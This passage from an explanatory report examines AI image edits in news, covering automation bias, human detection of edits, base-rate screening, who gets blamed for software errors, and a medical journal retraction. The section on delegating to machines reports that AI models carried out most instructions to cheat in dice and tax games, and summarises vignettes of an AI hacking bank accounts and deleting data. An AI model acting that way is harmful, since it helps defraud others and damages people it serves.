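These students didn't trust the aid blindly. They guessed that it was right about 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94. They also did better overall than the students without it, with 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84. A manager who looked only at the total would miss the harm, which was concentrated in the few cases where the aid failed. Those are the cases a reviewer is there to catch.

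The percentages can't be carried over to graphics work, because the participants were students in a simulator and Photoshop doesn't tell anyone to alter a politician's clothing. But like workers on a picture desk, the students had a reliable source as well as an unreliable one, and they often didn't consult it. On a picture desk the reliable source is the original photograph, which may not be open on the screen.

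Experience doesn't remove the problem. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and distinguished automation bias from complacency, which is poor monitoring of a system that usually works. Complacency appears when several tasks compete for a person's attention. It affects both experts and beginners, and practice alone doesn't cure it. Automation bias also affects both groups, in teams as well as individually, and training or instructions don't prevent it. Parasuraman and Manzey traced both problems largely to how people divide their attention. A graphics worker with three other jobs waiting is working under the conditions that produce complacency, and adding an equally busy approver may not help much.

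### Whether having to answer makes people check

The case for naming an approver assumes that people check more carefully when they know they will have to explain the result. In 2000 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in *Accountability and automation bias*, using a similar simulated flight task. Students who were told they would have to account for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer omission and commission errors than students who had nothing to account for. Students who had to account for something narrower, such as how quickly they responded, didn't get the same benefit.

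This supports the position that a person should answer for the edit, but only if they are held to the right duty. A graphics worker may be formally responsible for accuracy, but if the producer asks only whether the graphic is ready, the worker in practice answers for speed. Blaming the worker for inaccuracy after a false picture gets out is too late to make anyone check it beforehand.

A study of professional pilots complicates the result. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots used to computerised cockpits through simulated flights with similar opportunities for error. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect, perhaps because they already feel so responsible for an aircraft that an experimenter's instruction adds nothing. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation double-checked it more often and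 made fewer errors. The researchers found this link by comparing pilots' answers with their behaviour afterwards, so it could also mean that careful people are more inclined to feel accountable.

The pilots also tended to remember warning signs that had not been there if they would have expected to see them. This is a problem for anyone who investigates a false picture by asking the approver what they saw. An approver may sincerely remember comparing the graphic with the original only because they normally do.

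### Judging one picture on its own

The reviewer's simplest task is to look at one picture and decide whether somebody has altered it. Nightingale, Wade and Watson (2017), in *Can people identify original and manipulated photos of real-world scenes?*, gave this task to 707 people online, before generative tools were common. Each person saw ten photographs, five of which Nightingale had altered by hand with changes such as smoothing skin, adding or removing objects, bending buildings and reversing shadows.

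People judged 66 per cent of the photographs correctly, when guessing would have given 50. They recognised 60 per cent of the altered ones and wrongly suspected 28 per cent of the originals. They could point to the altered area in 45 per cent of cases, against 24 per cent by chance. In a second experiment, 659 people judged 62 per cent of a new set of photographs correctly. An interest in photography made no clear difference.

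People were better at spotting physically impossible changes, such as a shadow falling the wrong way, than plausible ones, such as a missing object or smoother skin. This suggests that AI edits will be hard to spot, because image models are good at making plausible changes. In *SAGI* (2025), 42 people judged pictures in which AI had replaced part of the scene. They were right 69 per cent of the time overall, but only 35 per cent of the time on pictures the researchers had classed as deceptive, which is worse than guessing.

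How easily a reviewer can spot an AI edit depends heavily on the software used. In a test in *CannyEdit* (2025), 137 people saw an edited and an unedited picture and were asked which one AI had edited. For several editing methods, they chose correctly 76 to 89 per cent of the time. For the newest method, ordinary users were right 49 per cent of the time and people with training or experience in AI images 42 per cent. The test included only successful edits and excluded people who did badly in a preliminary test. An approver's record of spotting edits made with one tool is therefore a poor guide to how they will do with a newer one.

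In *Attention Capture Is Not Detection*, Deng (2026) tried to find out where the process of detecting an edit fails. Webcams tracked the eyes of 59 people while they judged photographs, some of which had one object replaced by AI. The replacement was either small (5 to 10 per cent of the picture) or large (25 to 40 per cent), and either plausible or absurd. In one bedroom scene, a cat or a toaster replaced a dog, and an ottoman or a surfboard replaced the bed.

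The participants judged edited pictures 1,704 times and were right 841 times, about half. Their gaze had landed on the edited area in 1,381 of the 1,704 cases. People spent more of their time looking at large edits, but whether they recognised an edit as fake depended mainly on whether the new object made sense in the picture. Deng calls the study pilot-scale, webcams track eyes only roughly, and the statistical model did not account for some photographs being harder than others. The result still fits the older experiments well.

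It also fits Purcell's suspicion that the staff saw nothing unusual in the graphic. The new clothes filled a large area, so anybody who glanced at the graphic must have seen them. If Purcell is right, the staff failed at the second stage, recognising the error, and a rule telling them to look harder would not have helped.

People in all these experiments also knew that some of the pictures were altered and were asked to find them, unlike a producer approving a weather graphic at ten to six.

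Training helps somewhat. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, tested 32 American government intelligence analysts with real photographs and pictures generated entirely by AI. The analysts got 72 per cent right before a 30-minute lesson on typical faults, such as malformed hands and impossible shadows, and did 9 percentage points better afterwards. Half saw one set of pictures before the lesson and a second set after it, and the other half saw the sets in the opposite order, so easier pictures can't explain the gain. Earlier lessons had often made people suspicious of everything, but most of the gain here came from analysts trusting genuine photographs more. That trust rose by 14 points, although with so few analysts the true figure could be from 1 to 28.

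This doesn't contradict Parasuraman and Manzey, who wrote about training people not to rely on a machine, whereas Kamali and colleagues taught people what faults look like. Those faults came from the image models of 2024 and earlier, and lessons about spotting faults in hands become less useful each year. The training also used whole pictures, in which any part may contain a fault, while a delegated edit may change only one sleeve.

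Detection software also makes mistakes. In the *SAGI* test, programs trained on that kind of picture were right up to 95 per cent of the time, far more often than the people tested. General-purpose AI models did much worse on a different task. For *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) collected 200 genuine photographs of the kind people submit in consumer and insurance disputes, such as dented cars and spoiled food, and had six image generators imitate each one. The 136 human participants were right 64.8 per cent of the time, and did no better than chance on the two strongest generators. Four AI models never called a genuine photograph fake, but on average they recognised only 5.9 per cent of the fakes from the generator that was hardest to detect.

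The four models also tended to miss the same pictures, while people's mistakes were largely unrelated to the models'. A desk that asks four chatbots whether a picture is real therefore learns little more than it would by asking one, and it would gain more by asking one chatbot and one person.

### Comparing a picture with its original

A reviewer approving a delegated edit usually has a much easier task than the people in these experiments. The reviewer knows that software changed the picture and can check what it changed, if somebody kept the original. There seems to be no published study of how often people catch an AI edit when they have the original beside it. Participants in the *CannyEdit* test saw two pictures at once but weren't told which was unedited.

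Older research on change blindness shows that people can miss even large differences between two versions of a scene. Nightingale and colleagues point out that this happens even when the versions are side by side. People have to attend to the particular thing that changed, so a reviewer who glances from one picture to the other may miss a vanished ring or a new button. Comparing the pictures part by part would probably work better.

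Software can do part of this checking. *Edit Spillover as a Probe* (2026) describes a way to measure changes outside the area that somebody meant to edit. The program converts both versions of the image to greyscale and blurs them slightly, so that differences caused by file compression don't count. It then marks every pixel whose brightness differs between the two by more than 15 on a scale from 0 to 255. The spillover rate is the percentage of pixels outside the intended edit area that are marked.

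The threshold is a compromise, since software that lightened a whole face by 10 points would score zero, although the person in the picture might well object. Converting the picture to grey also hides changes between colours of the same brightness, so a red tie could turn green without being marked.

A lower threshold flags too many differences. *Less Supervision, Better Generalization* (2026) describes subtracting originals from pictures edited with Gemini, Qwen-Image and FLUX.2, three current AI editors. An instruction to replace a red bus with a yellow taxi also changed viewpoint, texture, shadows and reflections elsewhere. A careful retoucher would make some of these changes, since a taxi casts a smaller shadow than a bus. Others come from the tool redrawing the whole picture. The resulting map shows where the pixels differ, but a person still has to decide which differences matter.

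Handing that decision to an AI model isn't safe yet either. *ReactBench* (2026), a collection of errors by models that read images, includes a tennis scene from which someone had deleted a billboard. Given both versions and asked what had changed behind the net, the model answered that it saw no significant change. Another answer, about a baseball scene, wrongly described the edit as replacing a player's glove with a bat. These two examples don't show how often such errors happen.

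Changes made with generative expand are easier to see, because the tool mostly adds material beyond the old edge. If Nine's staff had laid their cropped copy over the finished graphic, they would have seen at once that everything below the crop was new. To check whether it was accurate, they would have needed a second photograph from the same occasion, or somebody who had seen what Purcell was wearing. A reviewer can therefore easily find the invented part of an expanded picture and still be unable to check it, which is a strong argument for not putting expanded pictures in the news at all.

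### A check on 140,000 pictures a day

A reviewer cannot compare versions when a picture arrives already altered and nobody supplies the original, as happened with SalamPix. Screening every incoming picture, even with a good check, is nearly useless at the volume Baig and Kietzmann report for DW, 140,000 agency images a day.

Suppose that 1 picture in 10,000 is altered in a way that matters, and that a check catches 80 per cent of those and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the genuine ones. These three rates are assumptions, but the total of 140,000 pictures on a typical day is real. Of those, 14 would be altered, and the check would catch about 11 and miss about three. It would also flag 5 per cent of the 139,986 genuine pictures, or 6,999. The desk would end up with about 7,010 flagged pictures, of which about 11 would be altered. If a person spent two minutes on each, the work would take 234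 hours, or 29 people on eight-hour shifts.

The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time. In the last row, the desk reviews only its own edited files against their originals, instead of reviewing agency pictures. The assumptions for that row are 200 edits a day, with an unrequested change that matters in one of every ten.

| What the desk checks | Pictures a day | Really altered | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Flags that are right |
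|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agency pictures, as assumed above | 140,000 | 14 | 11 | 6,999 | 0.16% |
| The same, but the check catches every altered picture | 140,000 | 14 | 14 | 6,999 | 0.2% |
| The same, but it wrongly flags only 0.5% | 140,000 | 14 | 11 | 700 | 1.6% |
| The same, but ten times as many are altered | 140,000 | 140 | 112 | 6,993 | 1.6% |
| Its own edited files, against their originals | 200 | 20 | 16 | 9 | 64% |

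Catching every altered picture would barely change the result, because the wrong flags come from the genuine pictures. For half the flags to be right, the check could wrongly flag only about 1 genuine picture in 12,500, and no human reviewer in these experiments came close to that. Reviewers like those in the 2017 experiment, who suspected 28 per cent of the originals, would flag about 39,000 of DW's pictures a day to find 8 altered ones.

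The AI models that Tan and colleagues tested flagged none of the 200 genuine photographs, which looks better, but 200 is too few to rule out many false alarms in daily use. A model that wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of genuine photographs would still flag none of 200 more than a third of the time, and it would flag 700 genuine pictures a day. If every altered picture came from a generator as hard to detect as the hardest one, the models would catch fewer than one of the 14.

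The assumed 80 per cent is probably generous for a human reviewer too. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues had people search cluttered images for particular objects. The searchers missed about 7 per cent of the objects when half the images contained one, and about 30 per cent when only 1 image in 100 did. People who rarely find anything stop expecting to. If only 1 image in 10,000 is altered, an approver could work for months without coming across one.

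The check is no more accurate in the last row of the table than in the first. It still catches 80 per cent of real problems and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other pictures. It works because the problem is common among the pictures it looks at. The calculation doesn't assume that having the original makes the reviewer more accurate, though it probably does. The rate of 1 wrong edit in 10 is a guess. Nair and colleagues found a higher rate, but they tested other tools and counted some changes that a newsroom would ignore. If only 1 edit in 50 were wrong, the desk would find about 3 real problems among 13 flags, which is still manageable.

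A newsroom can also reduce the first job by checking only the agency pictures it means to publish. If DW published 300 of them a day, the same check would wrongly flag 15. It would encounter an altered picture roughly every 33 days, if the pictures editors chose were no more likely to be altered than the rest. Dramatic war pictures are probably more likely than most to be both chosen and altered, so altered pictures would turn up more often than that and the check would be more useful.

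### When human review protects the institution

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms at the University of Michigan, based a broader criticism on these findings. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of software used in official decisions. The first flaw Green identified is that people mostly can't do what the policies ask. The evidence suggests that they don't reliably recognise bad recommendations or choose the right ones to override.

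The second flaw follows from the first. Because the policy promises a human check, an agency can adopt software that would otherwise look too risky, even though its faults remain. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can point to the official who had the final say. Green concludes that such policies give a false sense of security and let institutions avoid answering for their own decision to use the tool. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, a Tech Policy Press article, makes a related complaint that a reviewer who relies too heavily on the machine's output turns oversight into "procedural theater".

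Green was writing about decisions such as who gets bail or benefits, where the official often can't know the right answer for years, if ever, while a picture editor who has the original can often know in a minute. But the criticism closely fits Adobe's reply to Nine, which pointed to the approval step without addressing whether the approver could tell what the software had made up. It also applies to a publisher that answers every question about AI by promising that a human reviews everything. It applies less to dpa, whose ban on generative changes to news photographs doesn't depend on an approver spotting them.

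One reply is that people fail at oversight because organisations give them a job that can't be done well, and that the job can be redesigned. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, attributes automation bias to the user, the technical design and the organisation together. On a picture desk, all three can change. The operator can learn what the tool invents, the program can mark the new pixels, and the manager can judge the approver on accuracy instead of speed. That kind of accountability worked in the 2000 experiment.

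An organisation can also give approvers feedback. *Feedback and education improve human detection of image manipulation on social media* (2025) reports an experiment in which both feedback and educational material helped people spot manipulated images. The material gave no significantly greater improvement than feedback alone. Approvers get almost no feedback in ordinary work. When they wrongly pass a picture, nothing happens unless somebody recognises the error and complains. A subtle change to a stranger's face may never produce a complaint, so approvers can be bad at the job for years while believing they are good at it.

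Green answers the redesign argument by proposing that an agency should have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of oversight works. The public could then review that case before the software came into use. The proposal still allows human review, but it moves the burden of proof to the agency. At present a critic has to prove that the reviewers are failing, usually after somebody has been harmed, while the organisation holds all the records.

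A newsroom could produce that evidence fairly cheaply by slipping 50 pictures with known changes into a month's work and counting how many the approvers stop. If they stop 45, approval is a useful check, and it is fair to ask an approver why they missed an obvious change. If they stop 20, a signature on the picture shows only that somebody opened the file. The organisation would know that its check doesn't work for that kind of edit, and it could no longer blame the person who signed.

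## Whether having software to blame changes conduct and judgement

Green worried that a human reviewer gives an institution somebody to blame when its software fails. People can also blame software, as Nine did in its apology. If that excuse works, people might do things through a program that they wouldn't do themselves, and the public might judge them less harshly afterwards. Psychologists and economists have tested both ideas, though in studies involving dice, loans and bank fraud rather than photographs.

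### Cheating at dice through a machine

The best evidence on conduct comes from a game in which participants could earn more by lying. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) showed participants the same ten die rolls on a screen and paid them one US cent for every point they reported. An honest report earned 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes earned 60.

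In the first study, researchers randomly assigned 597 people to four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves. The other three had a simple program do the reporting, and differed only in how they instructed it.

| Who reported the rolls | What the participant had to do | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Enter each roll | About 95% |
| A program that followed rules | State, for each number from 1 to 6, what the program should report | About 75% |
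| A program that learned from examples | Pick one of three sets of sample reports: honest, sometimes inflated or always six | About 50% |
| A program that pursued a goal | Set a seven-step dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second study of 801 people, those who had a program could choose to report the rolls themselves instead. About half used the program, whichever kind they had, and their honesty rates were nearly the same as in the first study. People who choose to delegate might be less honest to begin with, but that can't explain the first study's results, because nobody in it had a choice.

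Köbis and colleagues think people hold back from cheating partly because they don't want to see themselves as cheats. Turning a dial towards profit lets them leave the lie to the program instead of spelling it out in a rule, such as reporting a six whenever the die shows a one. This doesn't explain everything, because even explicit rules cut honesty by about 20 points, which the researchers hadn't expected.

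The 15 per cent figure also depends on a strict definition of honesty. Only people who set the dial exactly to "maximize accuracy" counted as honest, and a setting one step away counted as partial cheating. But the main findings held when the researchers compared the size of the reported rolls instead.

In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in plain language for a human helper and for an AI model. By their own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for at least some cheating, much the same as with explicit rules. People did not ask the AI for more cheating than the human. When the researchers replaced the dice with a game about declaring income for tax, a small gap appeared. On average, people wanted the AI to declare 82.9 per cent of their income and the human 85.0 per cent.

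The bigger difference was in how often the helpers obeyed. Human helpers carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat fully, although they earned more by complying. The AI models carried out about 95 per cent in the dice game and 60 per cent in the tax game. Those models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old, and current ones may refuse more often. Still, a retoucher can object to an improper request, and a desk that sends the request to software instead may lose that objection, even if its requests are no worse than before.

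### What a vague request to an image editor has in common with the dial

"Make it look better" also gives the software a goal without saying how to reach it. Suppose a magazine editor would like a politician's face to be slimmer but would be ashamed to tell a retoucher to slim it. The editor can ask a program for a more flattering portrait and choose the slimmest of four versions. The dice results suggest that some people who wouldn't slim the face themselves would accept it this way.

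These experiments don't show that people who make vague requests usually want a dishonest result. The participants knew the true rolls and could tell from the words "maximize profit" what a false report was for. An operator who asks for a better-looking picture usually earns nothing extra if the edit makes it false, and may not expect that to happen. The request is also closer to the plain-language instructions than to the dial, and about three-quarters of those instructions were to report honestly.

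The studies also leave open whether using a machine changes conduct or whether vague instructions alone do, because no participant could set the dial for a human helper. An editor who tells a retoucher to "work your magic" may be taking advantage of the same vagueness. The plain-language study makes that more likely, since humans and machines got nearly the same requests.

Another difference is that the operator sees the edited picture before accepting it, while the dice players learned only later what the program had reported. But in a supplementary experiment by Köbis and colleagues, people chose an agent after seeing each agent's past reports. They preferred dishonest agents and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. Choosing an agent by its past results is fairly close to choosing one of Photoshop's options, and seeing the results first did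 not make these people more honest.

### Whether a machine earns its user leniency

It is harder to establish how other people judge someone who used a machine. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, ran an experiment with 149 people at a German university. Each participant tried to solve ten visual puzzles in five minutes, then decided whether another person's pay should depend on the participant's own answers or on a delegate's. The delegate was another participant for about half of them, and for the rest it was an algorithm that the researchers had programmed to make as many mistakes as the people in the room.

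The person whose pay was at stake could then add up to 40 units to the decision-maker's pay or take up to 40 away, with ten units worth one euro. After a bad result, participants who had relied on their own answers received 8.53 units on average, and those who had delegated to the algorithm received 12.96, about 44 cents more. A gap of that size would arise by chance about four times in a hundred (p = 0.041). When the delegate was human, the averages were 7.29 for those who relied on their own answers and 8.26 for those who delegated, a gap that could easily be chance. All four averages were rewards, even though the results were bad.

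The experiment by Feier and colleagues gives some reason, but not a strong one, to suspect that machines protect their users more than human delegates do. They tested the gap for machines and the gap for human delegates separately, but reported no test of whether one was larger than the other, which that conclusion needs. In a rough calculation from their published figures, the gaps are 4.43 units for machines and 0.97 for human delegates, and the difference of 3.46 has a standard error of about 2.7. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in five.

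The participants did not seem to expect leniency either. Of the 73 who could delegate to the algorithm, 41 did, compared with 35 of the 76 who could delegate to a person. That difference could also be due to chance. People mostly delegated when they thought they had done badly on the puzzles.

### When the person beside the AI gets more of the blame

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found what looks like the opposite. In four studies, 1,801 people read about a bank employee who processed loan applications with either an AI system or a second employee. The pair made a mistake, such as discriminating against some applicants, but the story did not say which of them had caused it. Participants then divided 100 points of responsibility between the two.

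The human was given 7 to 14 points more responsibility when the teammate was an AI rather than another person. In one study, an employee called Jo got 64 points when working with an AI and 55 when working with a colleague. Participants who imagined being in Jo's position gave themselves 56 and 45. Their scores were lower than Jo's, but working with an AI raised them by about as much.

Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to perceived autonomy. Participants thought the AI had less freedom to decide, so they saw the human as the one who could have questioned or overruled it. This belief accounted for a little under half of the effect in the study that measured it. The researchers also tested whether people took the blame because AI threatened their self-worth or because they thought it had less of a mind, but neither explained the effect.

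The result fits Elish's moral crumple zone, but a larger share for the human isn't always more than half. In the first study, people who imagined working with an AI gave themselves 48 points and the machine slightly more than half. All four stories were about bank loans, the researchers hadn't registered their plans in advance, and participants faced no consequences for accepting blame for a mistake they had only imagined.

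### Who chose the harmful means

The bank stories did not specify what the AI had decided for itself. Carro and Lagnado (2026) varied this in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. Fifty people read that a user had told an AI to make money, and that the AI had done so by hacking into bank accounts. They rated each party's blame separately from 0 to 100, giving the AI an average of 78 and the user 45.

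In a follow-up with about 160 people, some read instead that the user had ordered the hacking. The user's rating was then 87 and the AI's was 47. When the AI chose the hacking, the ratings were similar to those in the first experiment. They hardly changed when the AI, wanting power, also chose the goal. Participants seemed to care mainly about who had decided on the crime.

Participants treated people and machines differently. In another version, the AI told a human to make money and the human decided to hack the accounts. That human was rated 94, about 20 points higher than the AI for the same decision. A further experiment added the AI's developer, who had skipped security tests that might have revealed the danger. This lowered the user's ratings but hardly affected the AI's.

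Nine's account of the Purcell picture resembles the story in which the user set only the goal, so people who accepted it would probably blame the software more than the operator. The Photoshop tutor who disputed that account was describing the other story, in which the user ordered the harm. This helps explain why the argument quickly turned to what somebody had typed. By naming Photoshop, Nine also drew attention to the software's developer, which may have taken some of the blame off Nine's staff.

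### Where the blame goes when software can't take it

In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people blame software, which a court can't order to pay. They asked 199 people in the United States to act as jurors, each in two of four cases. The cases included a kidnapping scam with a cloned voice and an AI that deleted a company's data. The jurors divided the fault in percentages among the victim, the user, the company that supplied the AI, and the AI itself.

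Of the jurors who understood both cases well enough, 36 per cent gave the AI some fault in at least one. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked everyone to divide the fault again among the other three.

One juror had given the victim 10 per cent of the blame, the company 40, the user 35 and the AI 15. With the AI removed, the juror raised the victim's share to 25 and the user's to 45, and cut the company's to 30. If the company had to answer for its AI, its share would have risen to 55 and the other two would have stayed the same. Scaling up the three remaining shares in proportion would have given the victim about 12, the company 47 and the user 41.

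Nguyen and colleagues counted such shifts in two ways. In 73 per cent of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI, at least part of its share moved to the victim or the user instead of the company. This standard is debatable because this count includes every case in which the company did not absorb all of the AI's fault. The second count included only cases in which the victim or the user gained more than a proportional share, which happened in 27 per cent of the judgements.

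Even a small shift in blame can leave a victim without compensation. Under contributory negligence, a rule in American injury law, a victim who bears any fault receives nothing. It would be hard to shift blame to Purcell, who had only been photographed, but easier to shift it to an operator. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), people who judged scenes of AI systems behaving badly often also blamed the human in the scene for not understanding the system's limits. One said, "You can always just walk away." That is reasonable advice for someone arguing with a chatbot, but not for a graphics worker whose manager has told everyone to use the tool.

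### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments conflict less than their headlines suggest, because the researchers asked people to compare different things.

| Research | Who judged | What they compared | How much the software decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feier and colleagues | The person who lost money | Delegating to software, or doing the task oneself | All the answers | More generous to the person who delegated |
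| Nyilasy and colleagues | Bystanders, or people who imagined being on the team | A human beside an AI, or beside a colleague | The story didn't say | A larger share for the human beside the AI |
| Carro and Lagnado | Bystanders | The user and the AI in the same story | Nothing, the means, or the means and the goal | More blame for whichever had chosen the crime |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Mock jurors | The same case with and without the AI as an option | Varied by case | Some of the AI's share moved to the victim or user |

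The findings of Feier and Nyilasy can both be true of the same operator because they rest on different comparisons. Viewers might more readily forgive an operator who let Photoshop generate the midriff than one who painted it by hand. They might also hold that operator more responsible than if a colleague had done half the work.

The software's freedom to choose explains much of the rest. When the story did not say how much freedom the AI had, participants apparently assumed that the human was in charge. When it said that the AI had chosen the harmful means, they blamed the AI. The kind of wrong may matter too. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* reports an experiment in which 198 people read about crashes that a human driver or a self-driving car had caused by mistake. They blamed the car more, whereas Carro and Lagnado's participants had blamed the human more for the same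 act. But Carro and Lagnado's participants were judging a deliberate crime, a bank robbery, and an unrequested change in a photograph is more like a driving mistake.

*Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) compared two warning systems in cars. People gave the system a share of the responsibility if it used AI, but not if it was purely mechanical. People might therefore react differently to the same edit depending on whether a company calls it "automation" or "AI", although nobody seems to have tested this with photographs.

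The format of the question also affects the result. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, gave an AI a name, a hobby and other human traits, and found that people then blamed it more. When they had to divide 100 per cent of the responsibility, the AI's share rose and the company's fell from 29 to 23 per cent. When they could rate everyone separately, the company got no less blame than before. So people may blame the machine more without blaming the company less, and a question that makes them divide a fixed total can hide this.

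In Joo's figures, the AI's share of the blame rose only from 6 to 10 per cent, and the result depends on one-tailed tests, a lenient method that looks for a difference in only one direction. In every study, people blamed the company more than the AI.

### When the organisation blames its software

Organisations have blamed software for real decisions. In December 2020, Stanford Medical Center gave only 7 of more than 1,300 resident doctors a place in its first round of Covid vaccinations, while some administrators and people working from home got one. Joo recounts that the hospital's leaders apologised and attributed the oversight to "very complex algorithms". Protesting doctors chanted "Algorithm sucks", but some also carried signs that read "We don't trust them".

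Experiments suggest that blaming a technical fault can help an organisation. In 2004, the social scientists Charles Naquin and Terri Kurtzberg showed people a made-up newspaper report of a train collision. Some read that a technical failure had caused it, and others that the driver had made an error. The researchers also questioned people at their university during a real internet outage, telling them that either a computer fault or a human mistake had caused it. People held the train operator and the IT department more responsible when they believed a person had made the error, according to *Psychology of Blame*, an account by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance that draws on a popular book about persuasion. Naquin and Kurtzberg thought a human mistake makes it easier to imagine how things could have gone differently.

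Aerossurance objects that most technical failures also result from somebody's decisions about design or maintenance. Nissenbaum argued that people tend to stop looking for such decisions once they can blame a computer.

Srinivasan and Abi (2021), in *When Algorithms Fail*, came closest to testing an apology like Nine's. They told 157 Americans about an electronics retailer whose advertisement for a Covid charity had urged people to "Destroy the Chinese Virus". Half read that an algorithm had designed the advertisement, and the other half read that managers had. In both versions the company apologised and changed the headline. Participants could then donate part of their 150-cent fee through the company. They gave 20.71 cents on average after the algorithm's error and 7.84 cents after the managers' error.

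The researchers also asked how far a human at the company had caused the error, on a scale from 1 to 7. People who had read about managers averaged 6.29, and people who had read about an algorithm averaged 5.81. The algorithm group therefore judged the company less harshly even though most of them apparently thought a person there had caused the error. Nine may have benefited from its explanation in the same way, even among viewers who didn't quite believe it.

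Across eight experiments, people were less lenient when the algorithm had a human name or used machine learning, and when its task was interactive or called for subjective judgement. Generative expand uses machine learning, and deciding what a woman might be wearing below the edge of a photograph is a subjective task. These findings therefore suggest that Nine's excuse would work less well than the same excuse for, say, a miscalculated bill.

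Participants in the experiment also had no reason to doubt that the algorithm had designed the advertisement, whereas Nine's viewers did, because both Adobe and Purcell questioned the network's account. Nobody seems to have run an experiment in which an organisation blames software and the software's maker then disputes the claim, though that would probably be the most useful test for understanding the Purcell affair. Without it, the donation figures look like a best case for blaming software.

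Other research on organisations points both ways. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, a review of research on trust, describes one finding that customers hold a service company more responsible for a robot's mistake than for an employee's. It describes another that people are less outraged by discrimination, and less inclined to blame the organisation, when an algorithm is responsible, although their opinion of the company still fell.

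In Brooks's *Sorry, Siri*, a University of Texas article, Raji Srinivasan draws on the marketing research to suggest that companies should highlight any technology that supervises their algorithms, but "if you're using humans, it may be wiser to not publicize it." This advice is uncomfortable, but it makes sense if the aim is to protect a brand, because a human supervisor gives customers somebody to blame. News organisations that follow the press codes do the reverse and announce that a journalist checks everything. This gives the public a person or an institution to hold to account, and the organisations can expect harsher criticism when the check fails.

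### What happens to trust in the news

Nine also had to worry about whether viewers would believe its next bulletin. There seem to be no experiments on trust after a news organisation has blamed AI for an error. The nearest evidence concerns labels. *Quality Perceptions and Intended Engagement in Response to AI-Generated and AI-Assisted News* (2024) cites research in which readers doubted articles that carried an AI label, whether a machine or a person had written them. An apology that blames AI also tells the audience that the newsroom uses it, so the apology might reduce the blame for one false picture but make people more suspicious of the newsroom's other pictures.

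*Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, cites earlier research in which robots kept people's trust better when they attributed an error to a fault of their own than when they shifted the blame elsewhere. For a broadcaster, the equivalent would be saying "our desk didn't compare the picture with the original" instead of blaming "automation by Photoshop". Unlike a robot, though, an employee could lose their job over such an admission, and a broadcaster's lawyers may object to it.

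Newsrooms may also blame software when they assess their own errors. *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025) describes a study of short news videos in which an editor recorded every problem and whether AI or a person had introduced it. The editor attributed false information in a script to AI if AI had drafted it and a person had edited it, and to the person if a person had written it. On this basis, AI was responsible for 26 of the 34 problems, 11 of them serious enough to require refilming the whole video.

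A newsroom that buys software should keep a count of where its errors enter. But a person had worked on those AI scripts and left the false information in. If a newsroom records only the origin of each error, it will learn how often its software is wrong, but not how often its staff miss the mistakes.

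## How medicine, courts, police, property sales and universities assign the answer

Press codes protect readers who take a news picture as a record of what happened. Other professions use pictures to inform doctors, persuade jurors, sell houses or attract students, so they may have good reasons to assign responsibility differently. But some of the differences exist only because the professions wrote their rules at different times and for different people.

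### A ruler in a medical journal

On 18 April 2026 the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM) published a short item about an 87-year-old man with lung damage from a forest fire. Its photograph showed black casts (solid moulds of the branching airways) that had come out of his lungs, with a tape measure along the top to show their size. A commenter on PubPeer, a site where readers discuss published research, noticed that the tape's numbers made no sense. Between 30 and 40, the legible ones were 1, 3, 4, 9.

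Yuling Wang and Xiangdong Mu, who work at two Chinese hospitals, admitted using an AI tool to move the ruler. NEJM retracted their case study on 29 April, eleven days after publishing it. It was the journal's first retraction since 2020, according to Retraction Watch's *NEJM retracts case study for AI-manipulated imagery* (2026). Wang and Mu wrote in the retraction notice that they had been "unaware of Journal policies on image manipulation".

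Mu explained that the patient had been critically ill and that somebody had put the ruler down crookedly in a hurry. He said the authors had only straightened it and the scale was still accurate. That is hard to accept, because the printed numbers came out scrambled. If the software had only moved the strip of picture containing the ruler, the numbers would have moved with it unchanged. It must have redrawn at least part of the ruler, although nobody had requested that, and the ruler was the only object in the photograph that showed scale. If the new ruler was a tenth too short, a 10-centimetre cast would appear to measure about 11.

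Mu added that it would have been easy to fix the numbers with AI, but that the authors had left them alone to keep the data "authentic and traceable". This suggests they had seen the fault before submitting the picture. If so, that matters more than whether they had read the policy.

Medical journals hold authors responsible. NEJM belongs to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), under whose recommendations an author must be accountable for the whole work. The committee says a chatbot can't be an author because it can't be responsible for accuracy. Since 2023 the committee has also told authors to disclose at submission whether they used AI. Monnerat, a deputy editor at The Lancet, writes in *The NEJM Retraction and the Rules of AI in Research* that NEJM's editors used the retraction to remind authors that they must disclose both AI use and changes to images. Monnerat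 thinks the problem is undisclosed AI use, not AI use itself.

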